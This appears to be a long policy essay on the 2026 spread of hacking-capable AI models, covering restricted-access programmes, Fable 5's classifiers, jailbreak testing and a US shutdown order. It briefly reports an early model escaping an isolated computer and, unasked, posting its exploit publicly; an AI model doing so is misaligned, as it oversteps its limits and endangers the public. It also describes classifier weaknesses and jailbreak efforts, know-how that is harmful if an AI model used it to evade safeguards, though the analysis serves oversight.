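In June Anthropic predicted that "many other AI companies" would have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. The first came sooner, as the Chinese developer Zhipu AI had published the weights of GLM-5.3 by early September, about three months after the forecast and five months after Anthropic's April announcement. Anthropic's post *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) described the release as the arrival of the models that the head start had been meant to anticipate.

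Anthropic has an interest in describing a competitor as dangerous, but there is other evidence that the models are close. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also assessed GLM-5.3 and called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. In one test reported by Blanco (2026) in *GLM-5.3*, GLM-5.3 built exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

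A single Chinese company does not amount to "many", and the period that Anthropic named began only on 2 December. OpenAI has since built GPT-6 Cyber, whose results on Firefox and Linux suggest that it is at least as strong. But the number of rivals matters little to the head start, because one capable model with weak safeguards is enough to end it. The delay therefore lasted about five months. At the invented rate of 10% of the remaining flaws fixed each month, 59% would still have been open by then. At 2% a month, about 90% would have been.

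According to Blanco, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert pointed out that by 6 October nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to GLM-5.3, although its weights had been available for more than a month. Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models. It is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but a month is a short time, attackers don't announce which model they used, and the developer has no logs when a model runs on an attacker's own computer. Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, mentions recent cyberattacks in the United States and elsewhere without connecting them to any model. Investigators may never find out whether the attackers used one.

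### Publicity and the value of delay

Tom's Hardware and Garrity suspect that Anthropic withheld the model partly as marketing. The announcement did advertise the model, since a product too dangerous to sell sounds impressive, and the partners included large companies that might later become customers. As with GPT-2, though, a marketing motive wouldn't show whether the danger was real. Anthropic did far more than OpenAI had in 2019 to let outsiders check its claims. A government institute tested the model before most people had heard of it, Mozilla confirmed the flaws in its own browser, and reviewers from other firms examined the findings.

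Anthropic also published hashes of its reports on some findings it couldn't yet describe. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and changing one letter of the document produces a different code. Once Anthropic publishes one of these reports, anyone can compute its hash and confirm that Anthropic didn't invent the finding after publishing the hash. But in November the public list had only 7,349 entries, for findings that Anthropic had reported or planned to report, against 37,966 candidates. Outsiders also can't tell from a hash whether a flaw matters, so Anthropic could still exaggerate its findings.

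Withholding Claude Mythos Preview only gave defenders more time, and the value of those five months depended on who used them. Browser and operating-system makers were able to fix flaws that GLM-5.3 might otherwise have found first. Open-source projects benefited far less, for the reasons above, and Anthropic could have made the delay more useful by paying for more of maintainers' time at the start.

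Anthropic deserves modest credit for withholding Claude Mythos Preview, because it mostly did what it ought to have done, at some cost in sales. Some people will feel that a firm earns little credit for containing a danger it created. Anthropic did not put the flaws in the software, and some of them are older than the company, but it built a cheap way to find and exploit them, which is enough to give it a duty of care. In May it wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. A firm that believes this would do wrong to release the model to everyone. Anthropic would deserve more credit for help that went beyond its obligation, but so far it is hard to argue that its spending on repairs has done so.

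### The earlier decision to build it

The model posed risks even without a public release. In one test, a simulated user told an early version to escape from an isolated computer and contact the researcher in charge. The model escaped, gained broad access to the internet and contacted the researcher. Without being asked, it then posted details of its exploit on several obscure public websites. Anthropic admitted that it had not known how much risk these early versions posed when it first gave them to its staff. If the firm had never built the model, these incidents would not have happened, there would have been no list of 38,000 candidate flaws to steal, and nobody would have needed a head start.

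It is unclear when Anthropic chose to build a model that can hack. Carlini and colleagues say that the firm did not explicitly train it to do so. General improvements in programming, reasoning and working independently made the model better at both hacking and patching vulnerabilities. If that is right, a firm can't easily make a model much better at programming without also making it much better at hacking. The real decision was to keep improving its general models, and Anthropic had made that decision years earlier and repeated it with every new version.

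Anthropic is more responsible for preparing because it could foresee the direction of progress, even if the size of this step surprised it. AI models found under 20% of the flaws in CyberGym at the beginning of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. Anthropic also noticed early in training that Mythos Preview was likely to be unusually capable, and for the first time held a 24-hour safety review before letting its staff use a model widely.

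The best defence of building Mythos Preview is that Zhipu would probably have produced GLM-5.3 anyway, and defenders would then have faced it with no warning and no patches. This argument is stronger here than usual, because a rival did follow within months and Anthropic gave defenders the time in between. But it assumes that Zhipu learned nothing useful from Anthropic's success and would not have slowed down if the leading firms had, and nobody can verify either assumption. It also justifies building the model only to the extent that the builder uses its lead to get flaws repaired. Anthropic could have hired reviewers, paid maintainers and agreed on reporting limits with them while it was still training the model. Instead, it launched its free scanning service in October, a month after GLM-5.3 became available.

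## Restricted access programmes and who gets to defend themselves

Anthropic's head start mostly helped the organisations it had picked as partners for Mythos Preview. A week after Anthropic announced the model, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) said it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". OpenAI planned to give access to anyone who could show they were a legitimate defender. OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin said that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*. Yet in November OpenAI offered its strongest hacking model only to a small group of approved customers.

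### How OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber works

OpenAI started its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026 and offered defenders $10 million in credits. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who types "find vulnerabilities in my code". The request doesn't show whether the user means to repair the code or attack it, so the programme also considers evidence about the user.

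By November, OpenAI would check an individual's identity only if they had a paid plan and a physical security key, a small device that a distant thief can't copy. An organisation applies through an administrator and may have to describe its security work and how it plans to use the model. If OpenAI approves, the administrator turns on the looser safeguards for particular staff or projects. Users must agree to test only systems they own or have permission to test. OpenAI can't confirm in advance that they will comply, so it keeps monitoring them and leaves some safeguards in place.

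OpenAI released the first specialised model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, in April. The company had trained it to refuse less often and to analyse compiled programs without their source code. Vetted security companies, organisations and researchers got access first, while OpenAI expanded the wider programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how the levels of access differed in May, using a publicly known flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. When a user asked for an exploit, ordinary GPT-5.5 refused or offered a harmless alternative, such as a scanner for outdated versions. The same model wrote the exploit for a verified defender, along with a practice server to run it on, but wouldn't attack a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which only a few partners had, built that attack too, although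 nothing in the request showed that the website belonged to the user.

In August OpenAI reorganised the programme into two tiers, Daybreak Blue for defensive work and Daybreak Red for work that involves attacking systems with permission. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber in the Red tier completed 95.0% of requests on OpenAI's own test of advanced tasks, such as bypassing a login. The general model it came from completed 1.5% with normal safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. The table gives the levels OpenAI described in late November.

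| Level | Who can apply | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | No application needed | General models with normal safeguards |
| Daybreak Blue | Individuals, organisations and governments | Fewer refusals on some models, but generally not on the newest |
| Daybreak Red | Business and enterprise organisations | Fewer refusals on the newest general models, and GPT-5.6-Cyber |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Daybreak Red organisations with a separate approval | The strongest specialised model |

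In August, OpenAI said approved individuals could have Red access as well. By November, individuals could no longer apply for it, though a few had it as an exception.

### GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that the model exploited 948 Linux kernel flaws, 588 of them previously unknown, and found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in Firefox. The Linux exploits let someone who already has an ordinary account on a machine take full control of it, so an attacker would first need another way in. An earlier OpenAI model had produced 166 exploits in a July study, according to *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Cyber* (InternetUA, 2026). OpenAI had also sent Linux's developers 304 critical findings with suggested fixes. That is well short of the 588 previously unknown flaws, and it is unclear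 what happened to the rest.

OpenAI rates GPT-6 Cyber as Critical, the higher of the two hacking thresholds in its Preparedness Framework. In September it gave the same rating to GPT-6 Astra, a general model that people can use without joining Daybreak. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model* (Riley, 2026) reports that the security lab Irregular found the two broadly comparable, except that GPT-6 Cyber did better on long tasks with many steps. But on a set of attacks on widely used server software, GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks, while Astra with Blue access refused them all. Daybreak therefore mostly gives its members permission to use abilities that the general model already has. OpenAI could admit more defenders without building anything new, and a criminal who found a good jailbreak for Astra would get much of what the Red tier offers.

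A permissive model can also cause harm when its user is honest. OpenAI tested whether its models would attack easy targets next to their assigned target. GPT-5.6-Cyber did so in 5.51% of runs and GPT-6 Cyber in 0.07%. OpenAI saw no violations once it added safety instructions. That improvement makes wider access safer if the model behaves the same way outside the test.

### Anthropic's partners and Google's Fairwind

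Anthropic chose its Project Glasswing partners by how much damage an attack on their software could do. The roughly 150 organisations it added in June were based in more than 15 countries and included providers of power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Many were vendors whose code other organisations rely on, and each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got the model.

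In October Anthropic rebuilt its Cyber Verification Program around three tiers. Security teams use the programme to apply for looser safeguards, and by December vetted organisations could also use it to apply for Mythos 5.2, a successor to Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes this as the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2, which the firm makes generally available with stronger safeguards. As with OpenAI, vetting mostly determines what the model will do for a user. Anthropic keeps users' data for 30 days by default to look for misuse.

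Google launched its Fairwind Program in September with more than 650 partners. Flynn (2026), in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, says that the programme prioritises governments, operators of critical infrastructure and makers of core technology to give them an "adaptation window" before attackers get similar abilities. Partners began with a small, low-cost model that finds and repairs flaws, and Google later gave vetted defenders its frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, without the usual restrictions on hacking. According to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, Google checks applicants' security history and ethical record. Only a partner's own security staff may use the models, and the partner must track what they do.

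### A small circle or a large one

The best reason to begin with a small group of partners is that most people depend on software from a fairly small number of makers. Fifty well-chosen partners can repair the browsers and operating systems that billions of people use. A firm can also know fifty partners much better than it can know thousands of individuals.

Even a programme with few members can leak. Outsiders reportedly gained unauthorised access to Mythos Preview through a vendor, so a firm that vets its partners also has to worry about their contractors and suppliers. One incident doesn't show how common such leaks are, but the risk grows quickly with the number of members. If each organisation independently had a 1% chance per year of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one leak in a given year would be about 39% with 50 organisations, 87% with 200 and over 99% with 650.

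If an outsider uses a member's account, the firm can close it, and the loss is limited to what the outsider found before then. A stolen copy of the model's weights would be far worse, but none of these programmes needs to give partners the weights. A firm that can detect and close a misused account within hours can reasonably admit many more members than one that needs weeks.

Identity checks can be evaded. The spies who misused Claude in 2025 claimed to work for a security company, and a state could set up a real one to pass a check. Checks still make such attacks slower and easier to trace, and they probably stop most ordinary criminals, who don't want to give an AI firm their real names.

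But limiting access to a small group leaves out most of the people who have something to defend. Anthropic itself wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos* that some security experts and open-source developers went further, arguing that everyone would be safer if Anthropic released Mythos Preview to every defender. Such a release would also have given the model to every attacker before software makers had fixed most of the flaws it had found.

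OpenAI's objection to central decisions was easier to act on in April, when it rated its models only High for hacking. Once it had a specialised model that it rated Critical, it too started with a small group. OpenAI had always made some decisions centrally, since it writes the criteria and judges the applications. But letting anyone apply still differs from inviting 50 organisations, because the firm at least considers applicants it has never heard of. The sensible course is to limit an unusually dangerous model to a small group for the first months and then open applications, which is roughly what Anthropic ended up doing.

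### Who should come first

Hospitals, schools, volunteer maintainers and people in poorer countries all face attackers with better tools, and few of them get early access to new models. That doesn't mean each of them should have it. A hospital usually can't repair records software made by another company, because it has neither the source code nor spare programmers, so it is better off if the software's maker has the model. The hospital can fairly demand protection, but early access is only one way to provide it.

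The hospital also needs help with its own network, where nobody may have installed last year's updates. Google's charitable arm has put $36 million into 35 clinics that give free security help to more than 1,250 American hospitals, school districts and utilities. That is less than $29,000 per organisation, but this help probably does more for a small hospital than permission to hunt for zero-days. Volunteer maintainers, by contrast, write the code themselves and could use the model directly.

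Unlike most scarce goods, access to a model can be given to a second maintainer without taking anything from the first except computing power. The firms limit numbers largely because each new user might misuse or leak the model. If an applicant poses little risk, the firm needs another reason to turn them away, such as a shortage of computers or of staff to check applications.

When a firm does have to choose who gets access first, the strongest basis is how much harm access would prevent. Anthropic's estimate of how many people an attack could affect is only part of this, because it leaves out how much the model would reduce the risk. Suppose a company with 100 million users has an excellent security team, and access would cut its yearly chance of a serious breach from 2% to 1%. Suppose also that a maker of hospital software with 20 million patients has a weak team, and access would cut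 its yearly chance from 15% to 5%. Access would spare an expected 1 million people a year at the larger company and 2 million at the hospital software maker, so the hospital software maker should get it first.

Selecting by need would favour the organisations least able to protect themselves. These are often the same ones that would be chosen to prevent the most harm, as in the hospital software example, but they may also be the least able to use a model or keep its findings secret. Money and skilled people may help them more than access to a model. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* invites critical infrastructure organisations, nonprofits and open-source maintainers to apply, but does not guarantee them anything. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes more useful help, with security engineers reviewing the model's findings and helping maintainers patch the flaws.

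In "Fairness" (1990), the philosopher John Broome argued that when several people have equal claims to something and not all of them can have it, a lottery can be the fairest way to choose, because it gives each of them a chance. Linux and a hobby game don't have nearly equal claims, so a lottery between them would make no sense. But after the obvious candidates have access, a firm may have 2,000 similar maintainers and money to help 200. A lottery among them would take an afternoon, while ranking them on tiny differences would take months and leave room for favouritism. The firms' published terms don't mention lotteries.

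Ability to pay is the hardest basis to defend, because the people an insecure program endangers are often not the people who would pay for the model. OpenAI says that buying its products doesn't guarantee Daybreak access, but money still affects who gets access. Individuals need a paid plan and a security key, and organisations need a Google Cloud account to apply to Fairwind. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens (word fragments) that it reads and $40 per million that it writes. The search of OpenBSD with Mythos Preview cost nearly $20,000, which a bank can easily afford but most volunteers can't. A firm that admits volunteer maintainers on merit but charges them full price therefore still excludes most of them from work on that scale.

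### What the partners gain

Large partners gain a commercial advantage as well as safer software. Shao reports that OpenAI sees cybersecurity as an important way to increase its sales to businesses, and that the research company Gartner expected spending on AI cybersecurity to reach $51.3 billion in 2026, nearly double the year before. OpenAI lets approved partners build its cyber models into their own security products and client work, which ordinary Daybreak customers may not do. A small security company outside the programme then has to compete with products that can do things its own can't.

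Some advantage of this kind is unavoidable, because security companies make good early partners when they can protect many customers at once. Letting commercial interests influence the choice of partners is harder to justify. Applicants to Fairwind must go through their Google Cloud account team, whose job includes looking after paying customers. A firm could reduce this conflict of interest by having staff with no sales targets choose the partners, and by requiring partners to report flaws they find in shared software so that their competitors' customers benefit too.

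Daybreak is unavailable in some regions, and most countries had no organisation in Glasswing even after the June expansion. Patches to Linux or Firefox protect people everywhere, but possibly nobody in the programme is checking a small country's tax software. The firms can't easily verify identities in every country, and some governments would use the model for spying. These problems justify refusing particular applicants, but they don't justify leaving a country's critical software unexamined when the firm could scan it and send the results to the maker.

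### By what right a firm decides

Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Nolan that the most striking thing about the Mythos decision was how much people relied on a few private actors "who aren't accountable to the public". People outside the firm are entitled to a justification they could accept for its choice of customers, because the firm has helped to make attacks easier and that choice affects who gets hurt. Owning the model is not a sufficient justification, though it would be for a product such as a word processor.

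Health insurers face a similar problem when they decide which treatments to cover. In "Limits to Health Care" (1997), Norman Daniels and James Sabin argued that people who disagree about what is fair can still accept such decisions as legitimate under four conditions. The insurer must publish its decisions and the reasons for them, use reasons that fair-minded people would consider relevant, and let people challenge a decision. Someone must also enforce these requirements.

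OpenAI partly meets the first two conditions. It publishes the factors it considers, which include identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen the "broader cybersecurity ecosystem". These are relevant, but the last is so broad that it could justify accepting or rejecting almost anyone.

OpenAI does much worse on appeals. A support reply in the forum thread *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success* said that the programme allowed no retries or appeals. By November OpenAI allowed some people to try again, but its support staff still couldn't overturn a refusal or explain the checks behind it. This matters because OpenAI makes mistakes. It admitted that it had removed some people's Blue access while correcting a technical error of its own. It apologised and told them to reapply, with no guarantee of success. One user in *Daybreak Blue/TAC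 access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026) wrote that they lost access because of the fault after having it for more than a month, and then failed the new check. Some of those who lost access may never have qualified, but without an appeal nobody outside OpenAI can tell.

The firms have a fair reason for some secrecy, because if OpenAI told every rejected applicant exactly which check they had failed, it would teach impostors how to pass. An independent reviewer could see the evidence in confidence and overturn mistakes. The firms could also publish how many applicants they accept and reject by country, size and type of organisation, which would expose a bias towards large American companies without helping impostors. OpenAI gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to the US and UK government institutes to evaluate the model's abilities and safeguards, which is a separate job from reviewing decisions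 about access.

Published criteria, appeals and outside review would make the treatment of applicants much fairer. They would do less for hospital patients and schoolchildren, who never apply and whose safety depends on earlier decisions about how strong a model to build and how many people to admit. Those decisions need the backing of some public authority, but a single government isn't ideal. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of its newest models, and a hospital in Brazil has little reason to prefer that government's choice of whom to protect to Anthropic's. A review panel with members from several countries would give the hospital at least some representation.

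### Resilience instead of restriction

The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that governments and firms are putting too much effort into keeping models away from attackers. Restriction can work only briefly because other developers will soon catch up. It also concentrates power in a few firms and US agencies, makes other countries dependent on them, and may push those countries towards Chinese models. The think tank would rather put the money and attention into faster patching, stronger infrastructure and ways to detect break-ins without already knowing the flaw. It notes that the Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from the US cybersecurity agency's budget for 2027.

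The Stimson Center's forecast was good. It predicted in June that an openly available model with Mythos's abilities would exist within a year, and GLM-5.3 arrived about two months later. Its argument about resources is less convincing. The proposed budget cut didn't fund anyone's access controls, and a firm that checks its users' identities can still pay maintainers to fix flaws. Anthropic spent too little on repairs, but that doesn't show the delay was a mistake.

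Resilience also takes time. Hospitals may take months to install a patch after a maintainer has written it, and replacing old equipment takes years. If a firm releases a dangerous model before that work has begun, plans for resilience won't help the people attackers reach first. The Stimson Center accepts part of this, saying that temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos.

Its concern that temporary restrictions will become permanent is more serious, because the firms profit from selling privileged access and each new model gives them a reason to restrict access again. A firm could address this by setting an end date when it announces the restriction, and extending it only if the firm publishes evidence that defenders need more time, such as the share of reported flaws still unpatched. Project Glasswing had no end date. OpenAI said in November that all Daybreak Red customers would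 get GPT-6 Cyber within weeks, but it gave no date for individual researchers, who can't apply for Red.

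## The release, recall and return of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic ended its own restriction on 9 June 2026, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, by releasing one new model in two forms. Claude Mythos 5 went to the Glasswing partners with its hacking abilities unblocked, while Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with safeguards meant to block those abilities. Three days later the US government barred foreign nationals from using either form, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

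As late as May, Anthropic wrote that no company had strong enough safeguards for such a model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how quickly the company had gone from trusting only a handful of organisations with the model to selling a public version. Dianne Na Penn, an Anthropic product manager, told Fortune (2026) that the company released Fable 5 when it did because it had become more confident in its safeguards.

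### How the classifiers work

The safeguards had to be strong because the underlying model, Mythos 5, was slightly better at hacking than Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's system card, Mythos 5 wrote a full working exploit in 221 of 250 attempts on the Firefox test. Claude Opus 4.8, the firm's best public model until then, did so in 22.

Fable 5's classifiers work in two stages. A probe that reads the model's internal activity screens all traffic. When the probe flags something, a separate language model examines the conversation, and the two results together determine whether to block it. In most of Anthropic's products, Opus 4.8 then answers instead and the user gets a notice. After a false alarm, the user therefore usually still gets an answer, though a worse one than Fable 5 would have given.

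Anthropic trained the classifiers mainly on long tasks, which attackers need for large-scale abuse. In one set of exercises on Chrome's code, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 sessions, but only after an average of 27 turns, so an attacker might get some help from the model before being blocked. Anthropic reported at launch that Fable 5 made no progress on its hacking tests while the classifiers were blocking, though nobody in those tests tried to evade them.

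Anthropic later published a list of what the classifiers should block. The classifiers should always block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk work that professionals also do, such as developing exploits or testing a client's defences. They also block a large share of lower-risk work, such as scanning public systems or looking for flaws that other models can already find. They should allow debugging and repairs to known flaws, but sometimes block these too.

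Many of these unnecessary blocks are deliberate. A classifier can't separate harmful requests from harmless ones perfectly, so Anthropic sets it to block anything that does not look clearly safe. Anthropic calls the harmless requests caught this way a "safety margin". With this margin, the classifier will probably still block a harmful request that an attacker has disguised a little. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

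An invented example shows how many legitimate requests a stricter classifier can block. Suppose users send 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are malicious. A classifier that catches 99% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 5% of the others misses 10 attacks and blocks 49,950 legitimate requests, which make up about 98% of everything it blocks. If the firm relaxes the classifier so that it catches 95% and wrongly blocks 1%, it misses 50 attacks and blocks 9,990 legitimate requests. The stricter setting stops 40 more attacks but blocks almost 40,000 more legitimate requests, about 1,000 for each additional attack stopped.

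That trade-off is good if each of the 1,000 users gets a slightly worse answer and the attack would have shut down a hospital. It is worse if many of those users are defenders, because some of the work they can't do would have prevented other attacks.

A high catch rate also protects less than it seems to, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of getting through, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The firm therefore has to notice the failed attempts and close the account. To do this, Anthropic began keeping all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, including business customers' traffic, which some of those customers disliked.

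### What testers found before the release

In the month before the launch, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on the safeguards. It also offered rewards to outsiders who could break them. In a public contest, people made about 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours of work by Anthropic's estimate, but found no universal jailbreak. Two attempts succeeded on a single task. However, the contestants were attacking Opus 4.8, protected by similar classifiers, rather than Fable 5, and they couldn't automate their attacks or go back a step after being blocked.

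Anthropic's own automated attacker, which could backtrack, got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of mostly simple hacking tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 with its normal safeguards. The testing company Trajectory Labs found a way to use Opus 4.8 with Fable's safeguards to exploit a Firefox flaw, but needed five days to adapt its method to the final version.

The UK's AI Security Institute made faster progress. Within a few hours, its testers had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model through several steps of an attack, but not reliably through a whole one. They were still working on it when Anthropic released the model. The institute warned that its results were interim and that the time taken was not a measure of how Fable 5's safeguards compared with other models'.

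Anthropic published all this in the system card, where it also said it expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. A state's hackers can easily spend longer than that. Anthropic did not expect to keep them out for ever, but it wanted jailbreaks to be so slow and expensive to develop that it would notice the attackers before they could do much with one.

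### The order of 12 June

The first serious challenge came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also sells Anthropic's models through its cloud service. On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon told US officials that its researchers had got past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reports that at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

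A source at Anthropic told Axios that at 1 p.m. on Friday the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat" that it did not describe. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an order under export controls, the rules that restrict the supply of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the order covered every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including those who worked for the company. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off all of them that night. Nolan (2026) pointed out in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that the government had never before used export controls to halt a commercial AI model that the public was already using.

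The two sides give conflicting accounts of that Friday. The White House adviser David Sacks said that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official complained that the company had not taken the request seriously and had claimed Amodei was unreachable at a wellness retreat. A source close to Anthropic denied that there was a retreat, and said that the company's executives had been in touch with the White House within 15 minutes and had never refused to fix anything. Another source told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government several times before the release and that nobody had objected. Most of these people spoke anonymously, and outsiders can't tell who is right.

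The government relented in two steps. On 26 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" but left the ban on Fable 5 in place (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). Mythos 5 was the less restricted version, but the government knew who would be using it. The government lifted the whole order on 30 June.

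In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic announced a new classifier and commitments to the government. It will give official testers early access to its most powerful models and their safeguards, and promptly tell the government about serious jailbreaks. It will also assign staff and computing power to joint research and help write a voluntary standard for the industry.

### How serious the jailbreak was

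Anthropic argued in its defence that the jailbreak was narrow and gave attackers nothing new. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic gave the same problems to weaker models, and Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 all identified the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried could write the same demonstration, including the small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5.

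Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders would ask, and that the government's response did not match the report's contents. Administration officials, however, believed the workaround had unlocked Mythos 5's full hacking abilities, according to Fox Business. They offered no public evidence for this in the Fox Business article, and the comparison tests are evidence against it.

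One limitation of the tests is that Anthropic ran them. Another is that they measure only what Amazon's researchers obtained, which may be less than a determined attacker could have obtained by the same method. Even a minor result shows that the safeguards can be bypassed. An administration official told Axios that the government did not regard other companies' models as similar threats, because none was as capable as Mythos. On this view, GPT-5.5's ability to find the same flaws matters little, because a full jailbreak of GPT-5.5 would give an attacker much less.

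The jailbreak was probably minor. Anthropic replied that the method worked only on requests in the safety margin, which the classifiers block even though they are probably harmless. Moussouris's reading of the report supports this. Researchers at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI had no obvious reason to flatter the company, since it belongs to the Commerce Department, which had issued the order.

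Anthropic's new classifier blocks the method in over 99% of cases. The firm had trained the classifier to recognise this technique, so the figure is very weak evidence of how well the classifier would block a new one. The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

### What care a firm owes when safeguards can fail

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said that completely preventing universal jailbreaks was probably impossible. If so, a firm can't promise the public that criminals will never bypass its safeguards, and a rule requiring perfect safeguards would forbid the release of any capable model. The public still needs a standard for judging whether a firm did enough.

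A simple test would be whether anyone has found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic relied heavily on the fact that nobody had in its reply to the government. The test is easy to apply in one respect, because a single universal jailbreak is enough to fail it. But a firm can pass by not looking very hard, and even an honest search may miss a lot. If people with the testers' skills need an average of 330 hours to find a universal jailbreak, there is still about a 5% chance that 1,000 hours of testing will find none. Real attackers may also be more skilled or have better tools.

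The test also doesn't cover narrow jailbreaks, although a single unknown flaw revealed by one could do enormous damage if it were in a widely used program. And Anthropic expects somebody to find a universal jailbreak eventually, so passing the test can't be its whole justification for releasing the model.

Courts usually require reasonable care instead. In a 1947 American case about an unattended barge that broke loose, Judge Learned Hand proposed that an owner must take a precaution if it costs less than the harm it would prevent multiplied by the probability of that harm. Suppose another month of testing would cost an AI firm $50 million in lost sales and reduce the chance of a $10 billion attack like NotPetya from 2% to 1%. The extra month would prevent an expected $100 million in harm, so the firm should wait. Nobody knows the real probabilities, but a firm using this method must at least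 state its estimates.

A firm's care can also be judged by comparison with its competitors. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, compared the safeguards of four leading models in July. The safeguards of Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while the group broke those of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each. FAR.AI also proposed a minimum standard made up entirely of defences that some developers already use. A firm would seem to have little excuse for falling below that standard, since its rivals have shown that the precautions are practical.

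But matching competitors is not always enough. In 1932 Hand held a tugboat company liable for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios for weather forecasts. Most other tugs had none either, but Hand said a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. In June 2026 the industry had almost no experience of selling models as good at hacking as Fable 5, so common practice was a poor guide.

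Reasonable care is also not enough, because it covers only how a firm carries out a release, and some things are too dangerous to do even carefully. For example, someone driving a lorry full of explosives should take the bypass rather than go through a town centre, however carefully they drive. A firm therefore needs to justify the release itself by showing that the benefits it expects outweigh the harm it expects, and that no safer option would achieve nearly as much.

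Fable 5's benefits come mostly from programming, science and office work, because its classifiers block most security work. The hacking risk is a side effect of a product people want for other reasons. Many of the people at risk, such as hospital patients, may never use it, so the firm should do more than add up benefits and harms. It should also give these people's safety more weight than its customers' convenience.

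Anthropic has argued that blocking too much is better than withholding a model. In a later post on its biology classifiers, it explained that starting with a very broad classifier let people use Fable 5 while researchers worked on a more precise one. This is a good argument against waiting for precise classifiers, but a weaker one against waiting for testers to finish looking for ways around them. That testing might have taken only a few more weeks.

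A firm required to make a positive case for release has a conflict of interest, because it makes the estimates and also earns money from the model. According to a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, its members must judge which safeguards are sufficient and weigh the benefits to defenders. These judgements would be more credible if a firm published its assumptions before the release and a body such as the UK institute said whether it found them reasonable.

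The positive case should settle whether to release a model, and reasonable care should govern how. The search for universal jailbreaks is evidence on both questions. Anthropic did well on care, testing its safeguards more thoroughly than most firms would have and publishing results that embarrassed it. Its weakest decision was to release the model while the UK institute was still making progress against the final safeguards. A delay of two or three weeks would have been expensive, but the public later lost access to Fable 5 for nearly three weeks anyway. Waiting was clearly possible, since the firm had kept Mythos Preview off general sale since April.

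A firm that expects jailbreaks also has to be ready for them after the release. Anthropic did not announce a round-the-clock team to monitor reports, or a public channel for submitting jailbreaks that enable hacking, until after the order. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* praises the channel because anyone can use it without signing a confidentiality agreement, and researchers may tell other developers about the same jailbreak. But the channel doesn't pay researchers, and it doesn't cover jailbreaks that enable other kinds of harm. Most AI developers exclude jailbreaks from their reporting programmes. Anthropic is ahead of most competitors, but it should have had the team and the channel in place on 9 June.

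### A severity score for jailbreaks

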